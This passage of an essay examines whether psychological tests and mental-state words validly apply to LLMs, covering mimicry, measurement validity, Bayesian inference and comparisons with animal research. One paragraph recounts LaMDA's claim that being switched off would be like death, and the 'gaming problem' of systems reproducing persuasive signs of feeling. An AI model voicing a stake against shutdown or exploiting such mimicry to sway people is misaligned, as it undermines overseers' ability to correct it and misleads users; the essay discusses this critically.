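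Slime moulds show both the strength and the limits of this defence. In one experiment, they had to reach food by crossing a bridge containing quinine or caffeine, which they normally avoid. They hesitated at first, but after several days they crossed almost as readily as they would a clean bridge. Biologists call this habituation, a simple form of learning. The result is convincing because habituation has a clear behavioural definition and the experiment compared the mould's earlier and later behaviour, so nobody had to assume that a slime mould is like a person.

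But a word that applies to both people and slime moulds implies little about what they have in common. If "learning" covers habituation in a single cell, a network can clearly learn too, but we still wouldn't know how to interpret its score on a test for human adults. Voudouris and colleagues accept this, and warn that tests made for humans often don't suit other subjects. Such tests can lead researchers to miss abilities that those subjects have, or to credit them with abilities they lack.

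In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel defend a similar thesis about consciousness. They argue that the universe probably contains at least a thousand species capable of sophisticated behaviour, that these species are made of substantially different materials, and that some of the species with different materials are conscious. If so, consciousness doesn't require a body made of the same materials as ours. But Pober and Schwitzgebel think sophisticated behaviour in an LLM is poor evidence of consciousness.

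### Human-like answers from human text

Their reason is that LLMs learn from human writing. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, begin with aliens who build cities and hold conversations. We should assume that such aliens are conscious, because otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to have consciousness when equally sophisticated beings elsewhere lack it. The same assumption doesn't hold for a machine that engineers designed to reproduce the outward signs of consciousness. The argument runs roughly as follows:

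1. In people, certain behaviour, such as talking fluently about feelings, is a sign of consciousness.
2. An LLM behaves similarly because its developers trained it to reproduce what people write.
3. That would explain the behaviour whether or not the LLM is conscious.
4. The behaviour alone is therefore not a good reason to think that it is conscious.

Biological mimicry works in a similar way. The harmless scarlet kingsnake benefits from having coloured bands like those of the venomous coral snake, which predators avoid. The bands are a good sign of venom only where there are no mimics. The argument shows that someone who thinks LLMs are conscious needs other evidence, not that LLMs lack consciousness. It also implies that the same test should sometimes be interpreted differently in different subjects. Schwitzgebel and Pober reject the principle that we should give aliens and robots the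 same behavioural tests and draw the same conclusions from the same results.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch drew on research on animal pain to reach a similar view in an essay on YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Canada. Researchers look for markers of pain in animals, such as nursing a wound or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus once it becomes severe enough. Such markers helped persuade the UK to legally recognise octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient, or capable of feeling.

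In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's language models. LaMDA had written that being turned off "would be exactly like death for me". From a person, this would be good evidence of fear. But LaMDA's training data contained many believable descriptions of fear, so it could produce another without feeling afraid. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. A system without feelings can use human data to reproduce the behaviour that persuades people it has them, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

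Nonverbal behaviour can mislead too. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient whose face shows pain when someone presses too hard, so that medical students can learn how much force to use. The robot only registers pressure and displays the matching expression, so its wince isn't evidence of pain. An octopus tending its wounds is better evidence, because it hasn't learned from human data which behaviour people find convincing. Andrews and Birch would also take pain markers seriously in a robot controlled by a neuron-by-neuron copy of an animal's brain. The way a system acquired the behaviour therefore undermines the evidence, not the fact that it is made of silicon.

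They conclude that a marker open to gaming has no evidential value. By Bayes' rule, this is true if a system without feelings is as likely to show the marker as one with them. That seems about right for LaMDA's sentence, but less plausible for many of the constructs that psychologists test. A kingsnake can have the bands without the venom, but no program can keep getting new sums right without calculating in some way. If a construct is defined by what a system can do, a system that imitates it well enough over a wide range of new cases has it. Mimicry is therefore a strong objection to mental-state claims that rest on what an LLM says about itself, and a weaker one to claims about its abilities. It is also a serious objection to process claims, since an LLM may answer as people do because their answers were in its training data.

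Developers also make LLMs seem human on purpose. In *Behaviourism's Revenge*, Shevlin (2025) calls this anthropomimesis, to distinguish it from anthropomorphism, people's tendency to attribute minds to non-humans. Many users felt that they were talking to someone even with ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned their own statements into questions. Today's assistants take turns, repair misunderstandings and maintain a consistent character. Shevlin attributes much of this to post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

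### Starting from what an LLM is

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan thinks it is a mistake to treat an LLM as a strange kind of animal. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he argues that a creature has beliefs about the world only if it can correct them when evidence from the world shows they are wrong. A bare LLM only predicts text, so if someone asks it who first walked on the Moon, it is really answering the question of which words would probably come next in text written by people. Shanahan allows that a larger system containing an LLM, such as a robot that can look and act, may come closer to having beliefs.

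*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of twenty questions to illustrate a problem for experimenters. A person playing the game thinks of an object and answers questions about it, but an LLM can play without choosing one. It generates answers consistent with its earlier ones, and when the other player gives up, it names an object that fits them. If the user regenerates that last reply, the LLM may name a different object. A psychologist who asked what the model had been thinking of would be asking about something that didn't exist. Some newer models write out private reasoning before they answer and could choose an object at the start, but researchers would have to check whether they had.

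In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should understand an LLM through the problem it was trained to solve, predicting the next word in text from the internet, just as biologists understand an animal partly through the problems its ancestors had to solve. This approach leads to predictions that nobody would make about a person. For example, an LLM should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested this with a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Although the decoding rule was the same in both cases, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one.

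This is an ordinary behavioural experiment, but its hypothesis comes from how the model was trained. It can be run without assuming that GPT-4 is like a person, and it found a weakness that a test designed for people would probably have missed. However, LLMs are no longer trained only to predict text. When McCoy and others repeated the tests with o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, the model did much better overall but still did worse when the right answer was improbable. A full account of a current model would have to include what developers rewarded after it had learned to predict text.

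### How alike people and LLMs are in experiments

Researchers can measure part of this likeness directly. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, pooled by dozens of laboratories, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. The researchers gave each model the transcript of a person's session up to some point and recorded how much probability it assigned to what the person did next. A model counts as more human-like the more probability it assigns to people's actual responses.

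Binz and colleagues then compared base models, trained only to predict text, with post-trained versions of the same models. The post-trained versions were less human-like in almost every comparison. On average, human-likeness fell by 0.11 standard deviations in models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 in models trained to reason and 0.07 in models trained to process images. A difference of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. In the Qwen family, the drop from instruction training grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, although the base models were becoming more human-like.

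Post-trained models correctly predicted people's responses less often than the base models did. Varying less than people do would not explain this, because a model that always gave the most common human answer would assign too little probability to the others but still be correct at least as often as a base model. The losses were greatest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human errors from human text, and that training for correct answers removes those errors.

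These effects are small, but they matter for machine psychology because most studies test post-trained assistants. Post-training leaves a network's design largely unchanged, so networks of the same kind can differ in how closely they resemble people, depending on what developers last trained them to do. Training that makes an LLM a more convincing conversation partner can also make its responses in experiments less like a person's. Further training can have the opposite effect. Centaur, which was trained on people's responses, was 0.28 standard deviations more human-like on experiments outside its training data.

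The researchers also told the models about each participant, including age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. This made almost no difference to the predictions, even in studies of development, where age affects how people respond.

Predicting a person's next response is an easier test than taking part in the experiment. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* that a model making such predictions always continues from the person's choices, so it never has to deal with the results of its own. They turned 25 psychological tasks into programs in which an LLM's choices affect what happens next. They had no human data for many of the situations the LLMs got into, so they trained a small network for each task on the choices of more than 500 people and used it to estimate how likely a person in the LLM's situation would be to make the same choice.

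They also varied the LLM's memory, giving it no record of earlier turns, the full record, only the last six turns, the six most relevant turns, or summaries of past events. How well the choices fitted human behaviour depended on the task and the memory system. Memory improved the fit, but mainly because it made the choices more predictable, not because it made them more human-like. Unlike a person, an LLM has whatever memory the experimenter gives it. Such an experiment therefore tests the model together with the software around it, and the result may not apply to the same model in other software.

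*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) studied what a subject chooses to do when nobody sets the goal, which most experiments leave out. It compared 175 people with five models in a game about brewing six potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. On every turn, the player picked a potion, tried a recipe and learned only whether it had worked. After some practice, players had 144 turns with a free choice of potion, then a surprise test on all six, plus two new potions whose recipes they could work out from the others. The people got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes. Each model played a text version about 50 times.

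People got 40% of their recipes right during the free turns and 64% of those for the six familiar potions in the surprise test. They tended to learn the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in rotation. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the free turns and worse in the test, because they tended to find a recipe that worked and keep using it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people in its choice of goals and was almost perfect on the familiar potions, but its scores varied much less than people's. People often tried ingredients in the order in which they appeared on the screen, pairing the first with the second, then the first with the third, and so on. None of the models did this to a similar extent. When Molinaro and colleagues combined their measures of goal choice, all five models were further from the nearest person than people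 were from one another.

Some of the differences could have come from the way the models took part. To check this, the researchers had a later model, GPT-5.4, play on a website identical to the human version, and they reached the same conclusions. Neither limiting how much of the game the models could look back on nor telling them to act like a human participant produced the orderly search. But Claude did much better when the potions became acrobatic moves and the ingredients became actions such as "arch" and "tuck", which suggests that the format mattered for Claude, since the structure of the game hadn't changed. Its low score at potions therefore doesn't show that it couldn't learn such recipes.

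The experiment couldn't give people and models the same reasons for playing. People who rehearsed recipes for no reward were presumably curious or wanted to do well. The models had been trained to give good answers, and nothing in the game indicated that a good answer meant learning all six potions. The results establish the pattern claim that these models choose goals differently from people in this game, which is a good reason not to use such models as stand-ins for people. But they don't show whether the models lack curiosity, because a subject could have repeated the same recipe either from a lack of curiosity or because it took the task to be making successful potions.

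## The question-begging charge and the replies to it

A model that keeps brewing the same potion may lack curiosity, but only if it is the kind of thing that could be curious. Critics of machine psychology think that its experiments often take this for granted. Spelled out, their charge runs roughly as follows:

1. A test score is evidence that the test-taker has a psychological property X only if the test-taker is comparable to the people or animals for whom psychologists developed the test.
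2. A network is comparable to them only if it has a psychology in which X could have a place.
3. Someone who doubts that networks have a psychology therefore has no reason to accept that a network is comparable.
4. So the score gives that person no reason to believe that the network has X.

The conclusion applies only to people who have the doubt. Two researchers who agree that LLMs have memories can use test scores to argue about how good those memories are without begging the question. To persuade a doubter, a defender has to give an independent reason to think the network is comparable, or show that the score can count as evidence without assuming that it is.

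*Cognition beyond the human domain* (García Rodríguez, 2020) makes the charge of question-begging explicitly, but against claims about living things. It reviews *Pieces of Mind* (2018), in which the philosopher Carrie Figdor defends biologists who write that fruit flies decide and neurons anticipate. Her main evidence is that the same mathematical models fit people and much simpler living things. In the drift-diffusion model of decision-making, for example, noisy evidence for two options builds up until it reaches a threshold that triggers the choice. The model accounts for how quickly and accurately people choose, and researchers have also fitted it to the choices of fruit flies. Figdor infers that the same processes occur in both.

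García Rodríguez compares this to a traditional argument for other minds: other people behave as I do, my behaviour comes from a mind, so theirs probably does too. He imagines a man who hasn't noticed that all other humans have died out and that he now lives among automata that look and act exactly like people. When the man wonders whether his neighbours have minds, he decides that they do because one explanation for everyone's behaviour is simpler than two, but he is wrong. Similar behaviour could help him work out what a neighbour feels if he already knew that the neighbour felt something, but it couldn't establish that the neighbour felt anything at all.

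The research on flies had the same limits. It compared normal flies with mutants to see whether the mutation affected their decisions, and Figdor herself writes that it "did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions". According to García Rodríguez, anyone who infers from flexible behaviour that flies have cognition at all is open to "a charge of begging the crucial question at hand".

The story of the automata proves less than it seems to. The man's conclusion was false, but his reasoning may still have been good, since he had no reason to think his neighbours were likely to be mindless. People who doubt that LLMs have minds do have such a reason, because training on human text could produce human-like answers without a mind.

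Critics of machine psychology usually make the argument in other terms. Lin (2027) objects in *From Prompts to Constructs* that studies of LLMs rest on "untested assumptions", for example that tests validated on people remain valid for other systems and that similar answers come from similar processes. Lin is objecting to a lack of evidence, and adds that researchers could test each assumption. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* accuses AI researchers of a history of mistaking their products for theories of cognition, or even for minds.

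In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend some talk of minds in LLMs, but acknowledge that by writing of "cognitive biases" in LLMs they might seem to assume that LLMs have cognition. They reply that they could define a bias as an unexpected but systematic departure from the best performance. This removes the circularity, but it also turns the statement that LLMs have cognitive biases into a claim about a pattern in their performance, which the critics never disputed.

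### What the experiments assume

Suppose an LLM agrees with the statement "I worry about the future", an example from Lin. A psychologist who treats this as a sign of anxiety relies on three assumptions.

The existence assumption is that the LLM has anxiety at all. Lin points out that anxiety in people presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and that nobody has established that current LLMs have these.

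The equivalence assumption is that a score indicates the same thing in an LLM as in a person. Even if an LLM can be anxious, it might agree with most statements put to it, so a score that would be alarming in a person could indicate very little. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that psychologists check this assumption, which they call measurement invariance, even when they apply a test developed for one group of people to another.

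The same-cause assumption is that the LLM agrees for the same kind of reason a person would. A person who agrees is usually reporting a worry, but an LLM may agree because people in its training text often do.

One of these assumptions can be true without the other. A pocket calculator can add, but its correct answers have a different kind of cause from a child's.

In 2004, the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues argued that a test validly measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in those who take the test and variations in it cause variations in their scores. Most psychologists instead gather evidence of validity from how scores relate to one another and to other measures, as in Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary test of anxiety. Such evidence can mislead when the test is given to an LLM. Its answers about worry may correlate with its answers about sleep because people who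 write about worrying also write about lying awake, and it could reproduce that correlation without being anxious. Lin argues that good statistics don't establish what the score refers to in the model, if anything.

Under Borsboom's condition, a researcher can't first establish that an anxiety test is valid for LLMs and then use it to discover that LLMs have anxiety, because calling the test valid already implies that they have it.

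Freiesleben considers how someone who accepts Borsboom's condition might still measure capabilities in LLMs. One option is to find the internal components that produce the behaviour, but researchers have found them mainly for narrow matters, such as addition or facts about Paris. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, think these methods are too fragile to settle whether LLMs have anything like beliefs, and want to ground them in severe tests of behaviour. Another option is to identify a capability with the behaviour itself. But an LLM's success on one set of tasks doesn't cause its success on another, so this would mean dropping the causal half of the condition. One could also reserve words like "reasoning" for humans, but Freiesleben finds this too restrictive because people use them to describe and predict what LLMs do.

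Freiesleben's own approach defines a construct by its relations to other constructs, so it would define reasoning by its expected correlations with working memory and processing speed. Borsboom objects that this gives a word a meaning without showing that it refers to anything real. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks of relations may simply have been too sparse, and that researchers can give one LLM far more tests than any person would sit through. His approach avoids the circularity, but a researcher who takes it can claim only that an LLM's scores behave as reasoning scores should, and has to leave open what produces them.

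### Whether psychological words apply at all

Some philosophers think the problem lies in the psychological words themselves, and so arises before any test is run. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue that people and animals see and decide, and that it makes no sense to write, as many neuroscientists do, that a brain does. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, they hold that psychological words apply only to human beings and to what behaves like them, because behaviour supplies the criteria for using the words. In their view, computers produce the results that someone correctly following rules for handling symbols would produce, but don't follow the rules themselves.

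On this view, "this LLM believes that it is raining" is a misuse of words rather than a hypothesis, so no experiment could provide evidence for or against it. This objection is more radical than the charge of begging the question, which is that an intelligible premise lacks support. Bennett and Hacker wrote mainly about brains, which don't behave like people. An LLM behaves like a person in conversation but hardly anywhere else, so it is unclear whether it meets their criterion.

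Humphries, in *Do Brains Think?*, defends much of their case. The philosopher John Searle had accused them of confusing pain with the behaviour that justifies saying someone is in pain. Humphries replies that they explicitly allow that either can occur without the other. He finds a stronger objection in the work of W. V. Quine, who denied that a sharp line separates questions of meaning from questions of fact. If Quine was right, discoveries can change what a word applies to.

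Figdor's answer depends on science changing the criteria for applying a word. People once identified gold by its look, and chemists later settled what counts as gold by its atomic number. Similarly, she argues, scientists now use models such as drift-diffusion to help settle what counts as deciding, so biologists who say that flies decide are applying the word by its current criteria. She calls this view literalism. Some of her opponents say that the biologists are speaking metaphorically, and others that "decide" names a thinner property in flies than in people. Figdor replies that both views take the human case as the standard, and so beg the question against her.

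All gold atoms have 79 protons, but nobody has found a single feature that all decisions share, which weakens the analogy with gold. García Rodríguez suggests that cognition is more like a family-resemblance category. Its typical features include flexible behaviour, conscious feeling and concepts, but something can belong to the category with only some of them. If so, the best answer to whether an LLM has beliefs may be "in some respects", and experimenters should specify which ones.

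Literalism is also harder to defend for LLMs than for flies. A fly's choices fit the drift-diffusion model even though flies don't learn from human data. Centaur's responses match people's because its developers trained it on human responses, so the match is much weaker evidence of a shared process.

### Treating the property as a hypothesis

Many experimenters would say that they treat the claim that the network has X as a hypothesis, not an assumption. The hypothesis predicts some behaviour Y, and the experiment could refute it.

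Research on moral preferences provides such a refutation. Takemoto reported in 2024 that GPT models facing moral dilemmas seemed to value saving more lives and to put humans before animals. In a later study by Oh and Demberg, which Lin describes, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of these preferences. Some judgements also changed when the experimenters turned the instruction to answer in one word into a polite question. The experimenters didn't have to assume that the models had moral values, and their results count heavily against the hypothesis that stable values produced the answers.

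This reply answers the charge about the existence assumption. Researchers can test a hypothesis without believing it, so the experiment doesn't rest on a premise that a doubter would reject.

Critics can answer that the prediction Y follows from X only when X is combined with a second assumption, A, that the task works on a network as it does on a person. If the network fails, X or A is false, and a researcher who likes X can blame A by saying that the model misread the instructions. If the network passes, the researcher still needs A to argue that it would probably have failed without X. A consists largely of the equivalence and same-cause assumptions, so the reply leaves those unsupported.

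Researchers can test parts of A separately. For example, they can change the labels, which should make no difference to anyone who is weighing lives. A model that passed many such tests would give even a doubter reason to think that it was responding to the dilemma itself. But even perfectly consistent answers could have a different cause from a person's, and a given score could mean something different for a model than for a person.

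### Explanatory gain

Hagendorff and colleagues also justify using psychological words, by borrowing the distinction between thin and thick descriptions from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A thin description of a wink is that one eyelid closes quickly, and a thick description is that someone is signalling to a friend. For an LLM, a thin description might show how parts of the network respond to various inputs, while a thick one would use a word like "reasoning". Hagendorff and colleagues argue that thick descriptions are justified when thin ones can't make sense of the behaviour. They add that psychological words don't have to match specific patterns of activity inside the network, since such words don't match specific patterns in the brain either.

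This gives a doubter an independent reason to accept that the network has X, because anyone can check whether attributing X helps to explain what the network does. But an explanation can be empty. In a play by Molière, a student explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to cause sleep. Saying that the model chose to save more people because it values lives would be just as empty if it merely redescribed the choice. A substantive explanation would predict that the model chooses the same way when the labels change, and that prediction failed.

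The case for the thick description also depends on which rival explanation it is compared with. Nobody can predict an LLM's answers by reading a list of its weights, so almost any psychological description would do better. McCoy and colleagues' account, that an LLM is more accurate when the right answer is probable text, is a much harder rival. It mentions no mental states, and it predicted GPT-4's uneven results on the cipher, which the claim that GPT-4 understands the cipher would not have predicted.

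Explanatory gain can't support the other two assumptions. "Cautious" may be a useful word for both a person and an LLM even if the same score indicates different degrees of caution in them. Hagendorff and colleagues also don't require a psychological word to match anything specific inside the network, so the word's usefulness can't show that the network's answers have the same cause as a person's.

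The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further, arguing that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by taking the intentional stance has beliefs, and that there is no further fact about whether it has them. Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For example, a decent chess player can often predict a chess program's next move by supposing that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, though hardly anyone could predict the move from the program's circuits.

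On this account, the existence assumption becomes a claim about behaviour that anyone can test. Some critics find the account too generous. Grzankowski and colleagues note that a view like Dennett's might credit simple chatbots and chess computers with beliefs. A very demanding view might deny beliefs to anything that doesn't feel the discomfort people typically feel when evidence contradicts what they believe. Evidence that LLMs meet the more generous standard will not persuade someone who doubts that they have beliefs in a richer sense than chess programs do.

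LLMs also fail some of the predictions. Someone who treats an LLM as a rational opponent in twenty questions will expect it to have an object in mind, but Shanahan and colleagues pointed out that it may not have one. Dennett's account does not cover equivalence or support the same-cause assumption, since two systems can be equally predictable for quite different internal reasons.

Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, defend a related rule, the behavioural inference principle, which permits us to attribute consciousness to a system if doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour. They argue against researchers who would first look inside the machine for the computations that theories associate with consciousness. Scientists disagree about which computations those are, and neither brains nor LLMs are transparent enough to check. Besides, researchers developed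 the theories by studying behaviour. They had to agree on behavioural signs of consciousness, such as how people respond to pictures shown too briefly to notice, before they could ask what produced them.

Palminteri and Wu state the principle with Bayes' rule. If C is consciousness and B is the behaviour, then

P(C | B) = P(B | C) × P(C) ÷ P(B)

They set P(C), the probability of consciousness before seeing the behaviour, at practically 1 for other people, very high for other primates, lower for molluscs and lower still for LLMs, which are physically very unlike any system known to be conscious. The same behaviour therefore justifies different conclusions about different subjects. If a behaviour is nine times as likely with consciousness as without it, observing it raises the probability of consciousness from 0.5 to 0.9, but from 0.01 to only about 0.08.

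The principle doesn't assume that an LLM is conscious, because the starting probability for an LLM is low rather than 1. It also directly contradicts the equivalence assumption. But its conclusion depends heavily on the starting probability, which people disagree about. The principle doesn't establish that other humans are conscious either, since the starting probability for them already settles the question.

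The term P(B) also needs care. Palminteri and Wu observe that only conscious beings used to converse fluently, and that LLMs now make fluent conversation look like a less reliable sign of consciousness. Treating it as less reliable because LLMs converse without being conscious assumes that they aren't conscious, which is the question at issue. Evidence about how LLMs learn to converse can justify the same conclusion without that assumption.

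### Animals and other people

The charge may prove too much, because it would also apply to the way we attribute minds to other people. We cannot observe their minds directly, so we infer them from behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined a lifelong pen-pal. We would be sure that the pen-pal had a mind without ever seeing them. If a machine had written the same letters, Harnad thought, it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind just because it was a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we should attribute a mind by default, unless we have specific reasons not to.

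Critics answer that training on human text is such a reason. We also don't normally establish that other people have minds by testing them. We each know that we have a mind, other people have bodies and origins like ours, and everyone in the discussion already accepts that they have minds. Whether an argument begs the question depends on what the other side accepts, so a psychologist who tests a student's memory doesn't beg the question, but the same inference about an LLM does if the audience doubts that it has a mind. Two arguments of the same form can therefore differ in force without a double standard.

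Research on animals is a closer comparison, because sceptics there have strongly challenged psychological interpretations of behaviour. In experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, published in 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one and tended to go for food that a barrier hid from its rival. It may have understood what the rival could see, but to work that out, it would first have had to notice where the rival was and what stood between the rival and the food. A chimpanzee that had learned to avoid food in open view of a dominant animal could have used those cues directly, with no idea of seeing.

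The psychologist Daniel Povinelli argued that all experiments of this type have the same flaw, because any visible cue that would lead a mind-reading animal to the right answer would also be available to an animal that reads only behaviour. Philosophers call this the logical problem. It challenges the same-cause assumption, since Povinelli asked what made chimpanzees succeed rather than whether they had any psychology.

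Cecilia Heyes, and later Povinelli himself, proposed a way round this problem. The experimenter lets the animal look through an unfamiliar object that could be see-through or opaque but looks the same from outside. The animal then watches someone else behind the object. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues did this with great apes in 2019, using a barrier. All the apes then saw a person stand behind the barrier while an object changed places. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque looked towards the place where the person would mistakenly search. All the apes had seen the same scene, so visible cues, the obvious rival explanation, couldn't account for the difference. A sceptic could still propose that the apes had learned some simpler lesson about the barrier.

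So the charge didn't defeat animal research, because researchers tested the disputed assumption experimentally. That is a good example for research on LLMs, but controlling what an LLM already knows is a serious difficulty. Kano and colleagues controlled everything the apes knew about the barrier, whereas an LLM's training text contains many stories about people who can't see behind things, and outside researchers usually don't know what else is in it.

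Researchers can control the training text of small models. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe models trained only on sentences in which the subject and verb were next to each other. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two. Neither copying familiar sentences nor following a rule of agreeing with the nearest noun could explain that. This supports the claim that the models had learned something about grammatical structure, but it doesn't show that they apply it by the same process as people.

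The comparison with animals does not support the equivalence assumption, because researchers who study chimpanzees don't look up a chimpanzee's score in a table of human norms.

### Starting with an imperfect instrument

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes how physicists resolved a similar circularity. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they had to know the temperature, which required a thermometer they could already trust.

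Scientists developing thermometers began with the sensations of hot and cold, and accepted early instruments because these mostly agreed with sensation. They then used the instruments to correct sensation. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold, but the instrument gives a single reading. Scientists also chose boiling water as a fixed point on the scale, then discovered that its temperature varied with the vessel and the air dissolved in the water, and adjusted their procedures.

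In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type without assuming any of them was right. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed with one another, while air thermometers containing different amounts of air agreed closely, so he preferred air thermometers. Later, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature independently of any particular substance. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration, in which scientists start from a standard they can't fully justify and use it to build a better one.

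A human psychological test could be such a starting point for LLMs. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) sets out a procedure for adapting one. Researchers keep the theoretical core of the construct, remove wording that makes sense only for humans, and tie the questions to a model's observable behaviour. If the new test fails its checks, they revise the construct or rename it. They compare an LLM's score with a person's only after showing that the two scores mean the same thing.

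This is the best reply concerning the equivalence assumption, because it turns a doubtful assumption into a provisional one with a method for correcting it. But the history of the thermometer also shows that correction requires consistent readings. Regnault could prefer one type of thermometer because its readings agreed with one another. Tests of LLMs are often inconsistent. Lin cites studies in which trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, altered a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Physicists also started with differences in temperature that everyone could feel, whereas there is no agreed starting point for saying that one LLM is more anxious than another.

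Iteration can refine a measurement without showing that the thing people think they are measuring exists. In the late eighteenth century, chemists measured heat by the amount of ice it melted, and many believed they were measuring a fluid called caloric. The measurements remained useful after scientists stopped believing in caloric. Similarly, researchers might develop a consistent and predictive test of "anxiety" in LLMs and still conclude that it measures something else, so iteration alone can't settle the existence assumption. It also can't settle the same-cause assumption, because an air thermometer and a mercury thermometer can give the same readings even though they work differently.

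### "Just" predicting words

Defenders also accuse their critics of begging the question. Many people dismiss psychological claims about LLMs by saying that an LLM is just predicting the next word. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call this "Justaism", a label they take from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They object that people who argue this way seldom say which capacity LLMs lack, or why predicting words should rule it out. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that such dismissals repeatedly beg the question against those who attribute minds to LLMs.

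People who dismiss a system this way confuse what developers trained it to do with everything it does. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, and add that the dismissal leaves out post-training. Hussain and colleagues offer a parody in which humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction. They admit that the cases differ, since our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than any collection of text. But the parody is only meant to show that a simple goal can produce a complicated system.

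According to Grzankowski and colleagues, a debunking explanation must compete with the psychological explanation and be better than it. "It only multiplies matrices" often fails the first condition, because a person's behaviour can also be explained in terms of neurons, and few people conclude from this that the person has no beliefs. "It only predicts the next word" can fail in the same way. A system might complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by drawing an inference, in which case predicting the word would be a way of reasoning.

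The next-word prediction explanation also has trouble meeting the second condition, because every possible output is consistent with it, so it doesn't predict any output in particular. By contrast, the claim that an LLM matches superficial patterns predicts that small changes to a task will cause failures. That makes it a proper rival hypothesis, but it doesn't follow from the fact that an LLM predicts words.

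Another kind of dismissal is to define cognition as something only humans have. Hussain and colleagues accept that this is logically valid but think it unproductive. Scientists have often made progress by extending a concept beyond its first uses, as they did when they began studying emotion and self-awareness in animals.

The counter-charge is fair against these dismissals, but it doesn't apply to the more careful critics. Lin asks for evidence that the tests work, without assuming that LLMs lack any particular property. The counter-charge also doesn't defeat the mimicry argument. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that training on people's descriptions of their experiences plausibly explains in full why LLMs produce such descriptions, and that this explanation competes with the one that LLMs have experiences.

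Their proposal, modest inflationism, is to attribute to LLMs only mental states that we can understand in undemanding terms. A belief, for example, might be an internal state that represents something and plays the usual role of a belief in producing behaviour. They are much more cautious about consciousness. They treat people's readiness to see beliefs in LLMs as evidence of what the concept of belief covers, though they accept that science could override it. A sceptic will give this evidence little weight, since people also saw a mind in ELIZA. The definition of belief is more useful than the appeal to popular opinion, because researchers can look for states that fit it.

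### Which assumptions are circular

In Bayesian terms, someone begs the question if they start with a probability of 1 that the network has X. No result can then lower that probability, so the experiment doesn't test whether the network has X. People who start at 0 make the same mistake in reverse, as much Justaism does. Anyone who starts in between can learn from the results. Suppose a sceptic gives X a probability of 0.001, and the network passes four independent tests, each of which it would be nine times as likely to pass with X as without it. The probability rises to about 0.87.

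Assuming that the property exists is therefore circular only when researchers would keep the assumption whatever the results, which some do without noticing. If a study ranks ten LLMs by extraversion, every possible set of scores produces a ranking, and none would show that LLMs have no extraversion. A study avoids this circularity if it states in advance which results would count against the construct.

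The equivalence assumption usually lacks support, but it isn't circular. In the calculation above, researchers who take the figure of nine from studies of people are assuming that a network without X would pass as rarely as a person without X. They can check this with controls designed for networks.

One common use of the same-cause assumption is circular. A researcher concludes that an LLM solves a problem as people do, but the only evidence is a score interpreted by assuming that success has the same cause in both. In other uses, the assumption is a testable hypothesis. Experiments like the one with the apes and the barrier can test it against particular alternative explanations, and evidence from inside the network can test it more directly. Claims about traits often don't need the assumption, because a disposition can be stable and predictable whatever produces it.

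Consciousness remains the hardest case. Researchers can avoid begging the question by treating consciousness as an open hypothesis, but to test it they still need a behaviour that would be unlikely without it. Palminteri and Wu acknowledge that such behaviour is hard to identify in systems that developers have trained to display the usual signs of consciousness.

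## Guarding against false credit and false denial

Researchers who test a network can credit it with an ability it lacks, often because they anthropomorphise it. They can also deny it an ability it has, often because it doesn't show the ability in the way humans do (anthropocentrism). Psychologists who study animals and infants have made both mistakes, and their ways of catching them are useful for networks too.

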